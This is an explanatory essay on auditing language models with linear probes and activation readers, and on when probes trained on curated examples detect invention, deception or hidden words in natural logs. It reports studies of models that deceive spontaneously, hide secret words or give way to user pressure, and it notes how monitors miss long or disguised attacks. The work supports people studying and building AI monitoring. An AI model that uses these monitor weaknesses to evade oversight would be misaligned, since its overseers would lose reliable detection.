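Curated examples are usually short, and natural documents may not be. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe what happened when researchers at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

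where xⱼ is the activation at token j and n is the number of tokens. They trained it on short prompts, then tested it on prompts that contained whole code repositories, up to about a million tokens long. It missed 13.7 per cent of short attacks and 99.1 per cent of long ones.

Averaging the probe's scores over all tokens explains the failure. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score +4 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (200 − 50)/100 = 1.5, and the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is about −1, and the probe does not flag it. The activations at the 50 harmful tokens could be identical in both prompts.

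Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, but the highest of many random scores rises with their number. If the token scores of a harmless prompt were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 100 would on average lie 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100,000 about 4.4. Long harmless prompts would then cross a cut-off that had worked on short ones. Kramár and colleagues saw this in one probe that used the highest score. It missed no long attacks but flagged 82 per cent of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.1 per cent of short ones.

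The design they chose takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest one. Averaging ten tokens reduces chance variation by a factor of about three if the tokens are independent, and a 50-token request still fills several windows. This probe missed 3.0 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training a different design directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

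The new design solved the length problem but still missed 42 per cent of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data. In the clerk's case, the auditor should score the digits, or short windows around them, rather than average over a whole email thread.

### Too few kinds of example

Generating more curated transcripts helps an auditor cover natural variation only if the new transcripts include kinds of case that the old ones lacked. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) tested this for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. The test data came from 14 other collections,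 each representing one kind of case. The instruction collections, for example, include unjustified refusals and answers based on an outdated document.

Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations and fitted a curve to the resulting AUROCs:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^−k)

n is the number of training conversations, L and U are the curve's starting and final levels, and k sets its steepness. At n = m, the probe has made half of its total gain, so m measures how much data the probe needs to learn the concept. The median m was 22 conversations for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for following instructions.

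Instruction-following was not much harder to learn within a single kind of case. With training conversations of the right kind only, the median m was about 11 for instruction-following and 7 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies. The concepts differed in how well a probe worked across kinds. When Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the others, the average AUROC, T, was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instructions. With real conversations in place of generated ones, the figures were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59.

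An auditor can use T to estimate how much data is needed before seeing any logs. If the concept has K kinds, the number of mixed examples that do the work of one example of the right kind is roughly

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

Suppose the auditor lists six situations in which a clerk invents a value, such as a failed lookup, an empty record or two customers with the same name. If a probe trained on one kind has a score T of 0.6 on the others, R is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.4 = 5, so a mixed set must be about five times as large as a set of one kind. If T is 0.98, R is 1.2, so the mixed set needs to be only slightly larger. The estimate of R was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 collections with real data, but for only 8 of the 13 with generated data.

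Leaving out a kind of example can hurt a probe far more than having a small sample. When Checkervarty removed the real examples that matched a test collection, the other kinds still gave 95 per cent of the gain for high-stakes situations, but only about half for instructions. If real clerks most often invent values because a record is empty, and the curated pairs contain only failed lookups, adding more failed lookups will not make up for the missing empty records.

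Describing each kind of case to the model that generates the training data raised the AUROC on instructions by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generating models. But probes trained on generated conversations of exactly the right kind reached an AUROC of only 0.84 to 0.96, while probes trained on real conversations reached 0.99 or higher. Generating more conversations did not close this gap. The generated conversations lacked something that real ones have, so a probe trained on curated data can fall short even when the auditor has thought of every kind of case.

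### Instructed and spontaneous behaviour

The clerk in the curated examples invents a number because someone scripted it, whereas the clerk in the logs invents one because it has to fill in a field. If the auditor feeds a model a transcript that another model wrote, the activations at the digits come from reading an invented number rather than inventing one. Researchers call such data off-policy, and data the model generated itself on-policy. Instructing the model to invent a number makes the data on-policy, but the activations then reflect the instruction to invent.

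*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) measured the difference on Llama-3.1-70B. Each scenario contained a true fact and a question about it. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to answer honestly or to deceive. In the spontaneous version, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and a second model judged whether it had deceived. Every probe below used activations from layer 35, and all but one were trained on the tokens of the model's responses.

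| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed (last token of the prompt) | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC 0.063 below the one trained on spontaneous deception. It reached that score only with the best combination Luikham found, training on the last token before the response and testing on the response itself. In each setting, the average difference between honest and deceptive activations gives a direction, and the two directions had a cosine of about 0.5. If random variation were equal in all directions, using one of these two directions to detect the other type of deception would halve d′, from 2.9 to about 1.5, and give an AUROC of 0.85. The probe did better than that, but the two types of deception share only part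 of their representation.

Luikham also trained more specific probes to separate honest answers from fabrications and from omissions. The version trained on instructed examples did much worse, recognising 99.5 per cent of spontaneous honest answers but only 16.4 per cent of fabrications and 39.3 per cent of omissions. A probe that labels nearly everything honest may still be able to rank the answers to some extent, with cut-offs that no longer fit because spontaneous deception moves the activations less far. We can't tell from the reported accuracies whether this happened.

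Training on spontaneous cases helps in both directions, as the table shows. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects the obvious ones. Alternatively, the judge's imperfect labels may have kept the probe from relying on features of one setting. Spontaneous cases are hard to find and label because the model rarely fabricated without being told to. The spontaneous scenarios were also artificial, since another language model wrote them.

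### Wrong labels on the natural text

A perfect probe will score badly against wrong labels. Suppose that a fraction a of the examples labelled "invented" are in fact genuine, and a fraction b of those labelled "genuine" are in fact invented. If the errors have nothing to do with the probe's scores within each true class, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

where A is the AUROC against the true labels. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, a perfect probe measures 0.80. An auditor who labels the logs by comparing each licence number with today's records could easily make such errors. If a customer has renewed a licence since, the old number will look invented although the clerk copied it correctly.

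For deception, the correct label can be unclear even in principle. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that labeling a response deceptive requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals that current tests cannot support. In one benchmark scenario, the model plays a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was secure, which the benchmark counts as dishonest. But it also described its character's posture and steady voice, so it may have been writing fiction. In another test, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini was so hard to talk out of this that Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed its belief, in which case its claim to be Qwen would be honest.

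Wrong labels in curated data can also make a probe look too good. In Kumar's data, 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" answers contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. On the 4B model, where the share was 41 per cent, a perfect detector of actual lies could score at most about 0.80 by the formula above. Kumar's probe scored 0.998, and it did equally well on successful and failed lies. So it must have detected the instruction to lie, or an intention that follows from it, rather than the lie itself. The probe would have nothing to detect in natural text, where nobody gives such an instruction.

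Smith and colleagues consider using the model's written reasoning as the label, since a written plan to deceive is strong evidence of deception. But this would label deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan, and those are the cases where an auditor most needs a probe. They also consider detecting any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose, but that again requires knowing what the model believes.

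For some behaviours, an experiment can supply the label. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) does this for the influence of a hint on a multiple-choice answer by running each question with and without the hint. It labels the model as influenced if the hint raises the probability of the suggested answer by more than 0.1. Bazzani and Mossing's version counted only cases in which the final answer changed. A hint that raises the probability of a wrong answer from 0.30 to 0.45 would count as influence by the first rule, but not by the second if the final answer stayed the same. A probe's score can therefore depend on which rule the researchers chose. An auditor could label the clerk's numbers in a similar way, by checking whether each number appears in the tool outputs or messages the clerk had received when it wrote that number.

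### A model that does not compute the concept there

Sometimes the probe fails on natural text because the activations it reads contain no usable sign of the concept. For example, the clerk in the logs may have produced five digits only because they fit the context.

Luikham's data show that such an absence can be limited to particular token positions. A linear probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to answer, had an AUROC of 0.604. In the response, a few tokens later, the AUROC was 0.981 for the same model and scenarios. Since the first probe was trained on the same kind of data it was tested on, differences of wording, style or setting cannot explain its failure.

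In Checkervarty's tests, probes for following instructions worked on three models with between 8 and 27 billion parameters but found no learnable signal in a model with 1 billion. The smaller model may not keep track of whether a reply does what the user asked. But Checkervarty tested it at only one layer with one linear design, and on the larger models this concept needed the most data and the most varied examples, so the probe may have missed a concept that was there. The same uncertainty applies to deception probes on models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

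## How to run the transfer test and read its result

An auditor cannot tell from a low score on the logs which of these causes is responsible, but can narrow the list by training a second probe on labelled logs. This natural-data probe shows how much a probe of that type can find in the logs. Testing both probes on both kinds of data gives four scores. How much these scores mean depends on where the labels came from, how the auditor split the data and how they chose a layer.

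### Labels that do not come from the reader

The auditor needs a rule that labels each example without using the reader's descriptions. If those descriptions influenced the labels, the reader would match them automatically, and a probe trained on them would learn to imitate the reader. Bazzani and Mossing's hint test meets this condition because its labels come from a second run of the model.

Yen (2026) ran into the same circularity with another tool in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*. Yen changed a year in each of 176 short biographies, asked Qwen2.5-7B to split them into separate claims, and looked for claims in which the model had restored the original year. A classifier that detects whether one sentence contradicts another had helped to assign the labels, so comparing it with a probe on those labels would have been unfair. Yen added labels that anyone can check by searching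 the text. A claim counts as an override if it contains the original year and as a copy if it contains the altered one.

A similar rule works for the clerk. A licence number is invented if it appears in none of the tool outputs or messages the clerk had received when it typed the number. A program can apply this rule to every log, but it will mislabel a few cases, such as a real number copied with two digits swapped, and the auditor should remove those before computing any score. Many concepts have no rule that a program can apply. For harmful replies and instruction-following, Checkervarty required two language-model judges to agree with each example's intended label, then checked 30 to 40 per cent of the examples by hand.

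### Curated pairs and a natural sample

The auditor applies the previous section's repairs to the curated pairs, so that the wording within each pair matches, and the set covers every situation in which a clerk might invent a value and includes some lookups that fail and then succeed.

For the natural sample, the auditor draws logs at random and applies the rule. If one number in a hundred is invented, finding 100 inventions takes about 10,000 numbers. Searching for likely inventions with the reader or the curated probe would fill the sample with cases that tool already finds, making its score too high.

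### Splits, positions and layers

Splitting a curated pair between the training and test sets can lower a probe's measured accuracy. Yen's training data held two versions of each example with opposite labels. When a random split separated the two versions, the probe at layer 8 was right only 24 per cent of the time, because each test example closely resembled a training example with the opposite label. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 56 per cent.

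Logs from the same customer, office or broken tool also resemble each other, so a probe can learn to recognise their common source instead of the invention. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, avoided this problem on XSTest, a set of 450 harmful and harmless prompts that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos merged its 18 prompt types into eight groups, keeping each harmless type with its harmful counterpart, and always tested the probe on a group left out of its training.

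In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, probes identified a model's secret word almost perfectly, even while the model answered unrelated requests. However, the training and test sets both contained activations from the same fine-tuned copies of the model, so the probes may have detected which copy produced the activations rather than the word.

The auditor then tries the probe at every layer and at several positions, such as the end of the error message, each digit, and an average over the digits. The best window depends on the concept. Bazzani and Mossing found that their reader revealed fabrications more often as they averaged activations over longer stretches, until the stretch became longer than the fabricated passage. For models with a secret word, any averaging worsened the results, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the reply.

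Picking the best score across layers overstates how well a probe works. With 100 invented and 100 genuine numbers, a chance-level probe typically has an AUROC about 0.04 above or below 0.5. If the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B were independent, the best AUROC from 36 such probes would average 0.59. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, warns that it can still account for margins of a couple of percentage points.

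One remedy is to choose the layer without looking at the target data. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained a probe and chose its layer using only questions about cause and effect whose answers agree with common sense. Without changing either, they then tested the probe on 80 questions whose answers contradict common sense, and its accuracy was at least 96.9 per cent on all eight models. But the layer that works best on the training data can transfer poorly. In Yen's study, this method selected layer 20, where the transferred probe separated overrides from copies with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.98 at layer 28.

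The clerk's auditor can avoid both problems by choosing the layer on one part of the labelled logs and reporting the score on the rest. If there are too few logs to split, the auditor can shuffle the labels, repeat the whole sweep, and record the best score from any layer. Doing this 2,000 times, as Yen did, shows how high the best score gets by chance.

### The four cells

| | Tested on curated pairs | Tested on logs |
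|---|---|---|
| Trained on curated pairs | Whether the probe learned anything | Whether what it learned carries over |
| Trained on logs | Whether the natural-data probe also detects clear cases | How much a probe of this type can find in the logs |

Neuroscientists use the same design when they train a decoder on brain recordings from one situation and test it on recordings from another. Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023) argue in *Testing the generalization of neural representations* that the score across situations means little without the scores within each. Two situations can share exactly the same representation and still give a poor transfer score if the signal is weak in one of them.

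Tsatsos summarises this comparison as the share of separation that the transferred probe keeps. The formula from the previous section converts each probe's AUROC to a distance d′ between the classes. The share is the transferred probe's d′ divided by the d′ of a probe trained on the target data. If the transferred probe has an AUROC of 0.82 on the logs and the probe trained on the target data has 0.88, the distances are 1.29 and 1.66, and the share is 78 per cent.

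*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) gives results for most of these cells for a property of single words. On Llama2-7B, a probe trained on words shown in isolation had an AUROC of 0.94 on other isolated words and 0.91 on new words inside Wikipedia sentences. Across 12 models, the gap at the chosen layer was at most 0.04. In deeper layers, however, the transferred probe scored well below one trained on the sentences, so a test of only those layers would have shown a failed transfer.

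### Controls for wording and for arbitrary directions

A text-only baseline measures how well the text alone predicts the label. Tsatsos trained the same kind of classifier as the probe on four sets of text features: single words, words plus word pairs, short character sequences, and prompt length. The strongest baseline had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On a second set of prompts by other writers, the baseline had 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. The probe's lead on this second set was only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, too small to show that it detected anything beyond vocabulary.

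The right strength for the baseline depends on what the auditor wants to know. A capable language model with the clerk's whole transcript could compare the number with every tool output and label nearly all cases correctly, because the labelling rule uses nothing else. Yen's contradiction classifier did something similar and reached 0.998. Yen takes this to show that the contrast is easy to make from the text, not that the probe is weak. To find out whether a linear probe has merely learned vocabulary, the auditor should compare it with a simple word classifier. A comparison with a strong language model shows instead whether catching inventions requires activations at all.

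Training a probe on shuffled labels is a quick check for mistakes in the procedure. The probe's AUROC on held-out logs should be near 0.5, and a score of 0.65 would suggest that information is leaking between the training and test sets.

Yen's study also shows why the auditor should score random directions. The transferred probe scored 0.98 at layer 28, but 95 per cent of random directions at that layer scored between 0.09 and 0.91, so the probe's score is weaker evidence of a shared representation than it looks. Probes trained directly on the claims reached 0.96 or more at every layer, even when the two classes differed only in which version of the biography the model had received. Apparently these small sets of claims differed in so many ways that many directions could separate them. After correction for testing 21 layers, the transferred probe beat random directions only at the last layer,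 and even that result depended on how Yen drew the directions.

An ordinary error bar does not reveal this problem, because it shows how much the score would change with new test cases, not whether another direction would do as well. The clerk's auditor can check this by scoring 1,000 random directions on the logs. A transfer score of 0.82 is impressive if nearly all the random scores fall between 0.4 and 0.6, but not if they range from 0.1 to 0.9.

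### The reader's score on the same activations

The auditor runs the reader on the same activations and converts its output to a graded score, so that the reader also has an AUROC. For an NLA, the score can be the judge's rating from 0 to 10, without a cut-off. For an activation oracle, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a suitable method, which is to ask the oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment and measure how much more strongly the oracle favours one word than the other as its next token. The paper averages the results over both orders of the options, because an oracle may prefer whichever option comes last. An auditor could ask "Is this number invented or genuine?" in the same way.

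Repeated runs are necessary. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on their fabrication test varied so much between training runs that they chose not to use the test to compare reader designs.

Because of text inversion, a positive answer from a reader needs to be compared with a strong text-only baseline, such as another language model that is given only the question and the nearby text.

The probe also has an advantage over the reader because it was trained on hundreds of labelled examples of this exact concept. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a reader whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. The comparison is fair only at the layers and positions the reader receives. If the probe works at layer 12 and the reader receives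 only layer 24, the auditor should test the probe at layer 24 before attributing the failure to the reader.

### A worked example

Suppose the auditor has set aside 100 invented and 100 genuine numbers from the logs. The curated probe scores 0.97 on new curated pairs, and the reader scores 0.52 on the logs at the same layer and position. The table lists four possible outcomes for the remaining scores.

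| Outcome | Curated probe on logs | Natural-data probe on logs | Text-only baseline on logs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.62 | The concept is present and the reader missed it |
| B | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.62 | The logs hold a signal and the curated probe was at fault |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 | Neither probe found a signal, and the sample size limits what this excludes |
| D | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 | The wording may explain both probes' scores |

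In outcome A, the curated probe leads the text-only baseline by 0.20. The standard errors of the two scores are about 0.030 and 0.039. If the scores came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 0.050. Both classifiers scored the same 200 numbers, however, and they will tend to find the same cases hard. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) explains how to use this correlation:

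SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂

With a correlation r of 0.4 between the two AUROCs, the standard error of their difference falls to 0.039, so the difference is about five standard errors. If random directions score much lower than 0.82, the auditor can conclude that the activations carry a sign of invention. Before calling the concept unread, the auditor should read the descriptions of the logs on which the probe was most confident, in case the judge missed a hint.

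Outcome B would look like a missing concept to an auditor who had only the curated probe, because that probe keeps only about 15 per cent of the separation available in the logs. Checkervarty's results include a real case. Probes for instruction-following, trained on 590 conversations generated from a general description of the concept, had an average AUROC of 0.71 on the test collections, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on those collections.

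The natural-data probe is now the only evidence that the concept is present, so the auditor has to check that it detects invention. If most inventions come from one office with an old lookup tool, the probe may have learned to recognise that office. Splitting the data by office tests this. The auditor can also run the probe on the curated pairs. A score of 0.90 there would mean that the probe detects something the pairs isolate. A score of 0.50 would suggest either that it detects a quirk of the logs or that the curated pairs show a different concept from the one in the logs.

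In outcome D, a simple text-only classifier does as well as the probes. The model may still represent the invention, since the activations can encode the same thing that the wording reveals. To check whether the activations add anything, the auditor can keep only logs in which a lookup failed, half of them followed by a successful retry, and match the two halves for length and phrasing. If the text-only classifier drops to 0.5 and the probe stays at 0.75, the activations contain something that the classifier cannot find. If both drop to 0.5, the auditor is in outcome C.

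A curated probe that scores near 0.5 on its own curated pairs has learned nothing, so its score on the logs does not measure transfer.

### What an AUROC of 0.55 can exclude

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, worked out the standard error of an AUROC for studies of medical images. With n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples and an AUROC of θ, it is

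SE = √( [θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁n₀) )

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score above a random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ). For θ = 0.55, these give 0.379 and 0.390, and θ² is 0.3025. With 100 of each class, the numerator is 0.2475 + 99 × 0.0768 + 99 × 0.0878 = 16.5. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.041.

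The last column of the next table gives the smallest true AUROC that a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would detect as above 0.5 four times out of five.

| Invented | Genuine | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.55 | Smallest AUROC usually detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0.075 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 0.054 | 0.44 to 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.041 | 0.47 to 0.63 | 0.60 |
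| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.52 to 0.58 | 0.53 |

With 100 genuine and 100 invented numbers, an AUROC of 0.55 is compatible with no signal or a modest one of 0.62, but not with a probe that works as well as the one in outcome A. With 1,000 of each, the interval around 0.55 excludes 0.5, so there is a real but tiny signal, and a text-only score of 0.54 suggests that the wording accounts for it. Adding only genuine numbers soon stops narrowing the interval. With 30 invented numbers, the standard error would still be about 0.05 even with an unlimited supply of genuine ones.

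These error bars describe average performance, and an average can hide a strong signal in a few cases. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* gives an example in which a gender probe, tested on the same model each time, has an AUROC of 1.0 on matched sentence pairs, 0.70 on realistic text where 70% of sentences mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with even fewer mentions. The paper recommends reporting such a null result as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

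The clerk's version is simple. Suppose the activations clearly mark a share α of the invented numbers, which the probe ranks above a genuine number 97 per cent of the time, and do not mark the rest at all. Then

AUROC = 0.97α + 0.5(1 − α)

If α is one tenth, the AUROC is 0.547, so outcome C could mean that the activations strongly mark one invented number in ten, which would matter to an auditor. A faint mark on every invented number could give the same AUROC, but the two cases differ at the top of the ranking. With 1,000 numbers of each class and a cut-off that flags 10 genuine ones, the probe will flag about 72 invented numbers in the first case and about 15 in the second.

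### Why success proves more than failure

An auditor can refute the claim that no probe separates invented numbers from genuine ones by finding one that does, but can establish the claim only by ruling out every probe. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if a probe gives different outputs for two states, the model's representations of them must differ. If the outputs are the same, the representations may be the same or may differ in a way that the probe discards. A linear probe discards almost everything in an activation because it reduces 4,096 entries to one number.

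In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to a model's activations at one of nine numbered sentences and trained a probe to identify the sentence. The probe was right 99.1 per cent of the time on OLMo 3 32B, but the accuracy of frozen probes dropped when the text or numbering changed. Rubin and colleagues point out that this drop does not mean the information about location was gone.

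If the probe succeeds on natural text, the activations contain information about the concept, but the model may not have learned it. In a network with random weights, like those discussed earlier, the same kind of probe identified the sentence 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent for shuffled labels.

The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if every probe researchers try fails, they have strong though defeasible evidence that the information is absent. How strong the evidence is depends on whether those probes cover the ways a model could encode the concept.

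| Where the concept could be hiding | Result that makes this unlikely |
|---|---|
| Another layer or token | The natural-data probe fails at every layer, on the error message, on the digits and just after them |
| A nonlinear encoding | A small neural network also fails |
| Too little training data | The score stays flat when the auditor doubles the training set |
| Wrong labels | A hand check of random logs finds few errors |
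| A few strongly marked cases | The highest-scoring logs contain no excess of invented numbers |
| A fault in the procedure | The same code, run on the same logs, detects another property that is certainly there, such as which tool the clerk called |

If the clerk's logs pass all six checks with 1,000 examples of each class, the auditor can reasonably say that the concept is probably absent there in any form these probes could use, and that an average AUROC above about 0.58 is unlikely. The curated probe's AUROC of 0.97 on curated pairs also shows that the model can represent an invented number when the transcript draws attention to it, though it apparently doesn't when it fills in a form without comment. If the curated probe had failed on curated pairs too, the auditor could not draw that contrast.

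### Whether the curated probe is worth training

The natural-data probe's score distinguishes outcome B from outcome C, and in outcome A it is higher than the curated probe's score. An auditor with enough labelled logs to train the natural-data probe might reasonably skip the curated pairs.

There are usually too few labelled examples from natural text to train a probe on them. Checkervarty notes that labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts people most want to monitor. Testing a probe takes fewer labels than training one. With 30 invented numbers and 3,000 genuine ones, an auditor can measure the AUROC of a probe trained on curated text to within about 0.05. A probe trained on natural text with 24 of those invented numbers and tested on the other six would have to learn 4,096 weights from examples that may cover only one or two of the situations in which clerks invent numbers.

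Natural labels are also confounded. Kazei studied whether probes can predict if a small model will answer a factual question correctly. Many benchmarks for this task mix easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training cutoff, so nearly all the wrong answers concern recent events and a probe can succeed by detecting dates. Kazei added obscure questions about older events, which the model got wrong about two thirds of the time. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe then beat the strongest question-only baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, within the variation between test folds.

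A curated probe was not trained on the logs, so it cannot have learned that one office invents more numbers than another. A confound could produce a high transfer score only if it correlated with invention in the same direction in both the curated pairs and the logs. A score of 0.82 from the curated probe is therefore better evidence about invention than 0.85 from the natural-data probe, although the natural-data probe is the better detector.

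A probe trained on natural data can also be specific to the dataset it was trained on. When Kazei moved correctness probes between three sets of questions without retraining, the probe on Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81 per cent of its margin over always guessing the most common answer, while the probes on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of theirs. An auditor with thousands of reliable labels from many offices and tools should train on the logs and use the curated pairs to check what the probe detects. An auditor with only a few dozen labels is better off training on the curated pairs and keeping every labelled log for testing.

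## Cases where the concept was present but unread

To show that a concept is present but unread, an auditor needs a probe that detects it in natural text, a text-only baseline that does worse, and a reader that misses it on the same activations. Researchers have reported several such results for hidden words, answers that changed under pressure from a user, and a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Most of these experiments do not meet all three requirements. Some of the reader's apparent failures also come from how researchers questioned or scored it.

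### Oracles that learn not to name a hidden word

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva found that activation oracles trained on the activations of a model that hides a word were worse at reading that model than oracles trained on other activations, the opposite of what an auditor might expect. They made 20 copies of Qwen3-8B and trained each to play a guessing game without saying its secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). Half the copies learned to give clues and half to refuse. The researchers then trained oracles on activations from these copies and asked each oracle to name the word. The table shows the results for copies that gave clues and had been trained only on the game.

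| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on a "leaf" copy could still name other words. When Bersia and Gaintseva made a copy that hid both leaf and moon, the leaf oracle gave a low probability to leaf and a much higher one to moon, and the moon oracle did the reverse. One plausible reason is that every activation the leaf oracle was trained on carried the same trace of leaf, whatever the question, so the trace never helped it choose between answers. For copies that refused to give clues, every oracle did worse and the oracles differed less.

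Linear probes can identify a word that a model is hiding from the model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva studied copies of a model, each hiding one of five words. They averaged the activations over each reply and trained probes to tell which word the copy was hiding, or whether the reply came from the original model. Accuracy was above 98 per cent at all three layers tested, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. This held even when the copy was only answering questions such as "What is 15 times 27?"

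As noted in the section on the transfer test, these probes may have detected the copy instead of the word. Bersia and Gaintseva partly address this objection in another test, where they trained a probe on one combination of copy type, training mixture and prompting condition, then tested it on all the others. When the copy type or mixture changes, the test activations come from a different copy, so a fingerprint of the first copy would not help. They report that the trace transfers across many of these conditions. However, copies that hide the same word shared some training conversations, so they may also share a fingerprint. The transfer test also left out the unrelated questions, which are the closest the study comes to naturalistic data. The study therefore covers the cell for curated training and curated testing in the four-cell design, and adds transfer between kinds of curated prompt.

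The researchers also probed the oracles' activations while they answered. When the copies were giving clues, a probe on the leaf oracle identified the hidden word 93.0 per cent of the time, compared with 94.3 per cent for the oracle trained on the original model. Losing all trace of leaf could have lowered the probe's accuracy by up to 20 points, since leaf was one of five equally common words. But in the leaf oracle's scores for the next token, "leaf" had a median rank of 8,788, compared with 3 in the oracle trained on the original model.

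This probe has a flaw, because it averages activations over the oracle's written answer. If the leaf oracle always writes "tree" for a leaf copy, the probe can learn to recognise "tree". Bersia and Gaintseva got better evidence by undoing the training changes to layers 18 to 23, after which the oracle again gave its own word a higher probability. The information must therefore have reached the oracle, and training had changed how the oracle used it.

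### Whether pressure changed the model's answer

Sood tested whether a user's pressure changed a model's answer, which is closer to what an auditor would ask. He asked a model each question twice, once plainly and once with an influence, such as a stated preference or a claim that most people chose option C. A trial counted as swayed if the model switched to the option the influence favoured. He then used an NLA to describe the activation at the last token of the influenced prompt, just before the answer.

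Sood scored the descriptions by training a classifier on their words and word pairs and testing it only on questions it had not seen. He trained a linear probe on the same activations with the same split. The table gives AUROCs for two kinds of influence on survey questions about people's opinions.

| What the classifier sees | A persona with a stated preference | A claim about what most people chose |
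|---|---|---|
| The NLA's description | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| The model's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
| One dimension of the activation | 0.490 | 0.765 |
| The activation, through a linear probe | 0.683 | 0.859 |

The same kind of classifier could recover the model's chosen answer from the descriptions at 0.98 or better, and the direction of the pressure at 0.81 and 0.92 where Sood could measure it. But the descriptions did no better than the answer alone at showing whether the pressure had caused the answer.

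The case for a missed concept is strong for claims about the majority, where the probe scores 0.28 higher than the description and a single dimension is enough to beat the description. But for personas, the probe scores only 0.07 higher than the answer alone, and one dimension does no better than chance. On a third dataset, in which users state opinions about 32 claims, the descriptions scored between 0.829 and 0.920 and the probe's lead was below 0.1. Sood thinks this dataset was easier, because many trials share wording and the pressure worked 47 per cent of the time, against 6 to 23 per cent on the survey questions.

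The probe may also have detected how close the two options were rather than influence itself. Whether a trial counts as swayed depends on a separate run that the model has no access to, but a model is easier to sway when the options are close, and the activation could encode that closeness. The NLA would then have omitted a useful predictor of being swayed, which is less serious than omitting the model's own record of having been swayed.

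To find out why the descriptions leave this out, Sood also added a sentence to 200 descriptions for each model, saying whether the user's opinion had influenced the model. If that fact helped the reconstructor rebuild the activation, a true sentence should have given a closer match than a false one. It did not, and both gave a worse match than an unrelated sentence of similar length. Sood concludes that training never rewarded the verbalizer for reporting the link, which is one of the reasons Bazzani and Mossing give for such omissions.

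The test has two weaknesses. Sood ran it on the dataset of 32 claims, where the descriptions already predicted the outcome well, rather than on the survey questions, where the gap was largest. Also, the reconstructor was probably never trained on sentences of this kind, so it might have failed to use a helpful fact.

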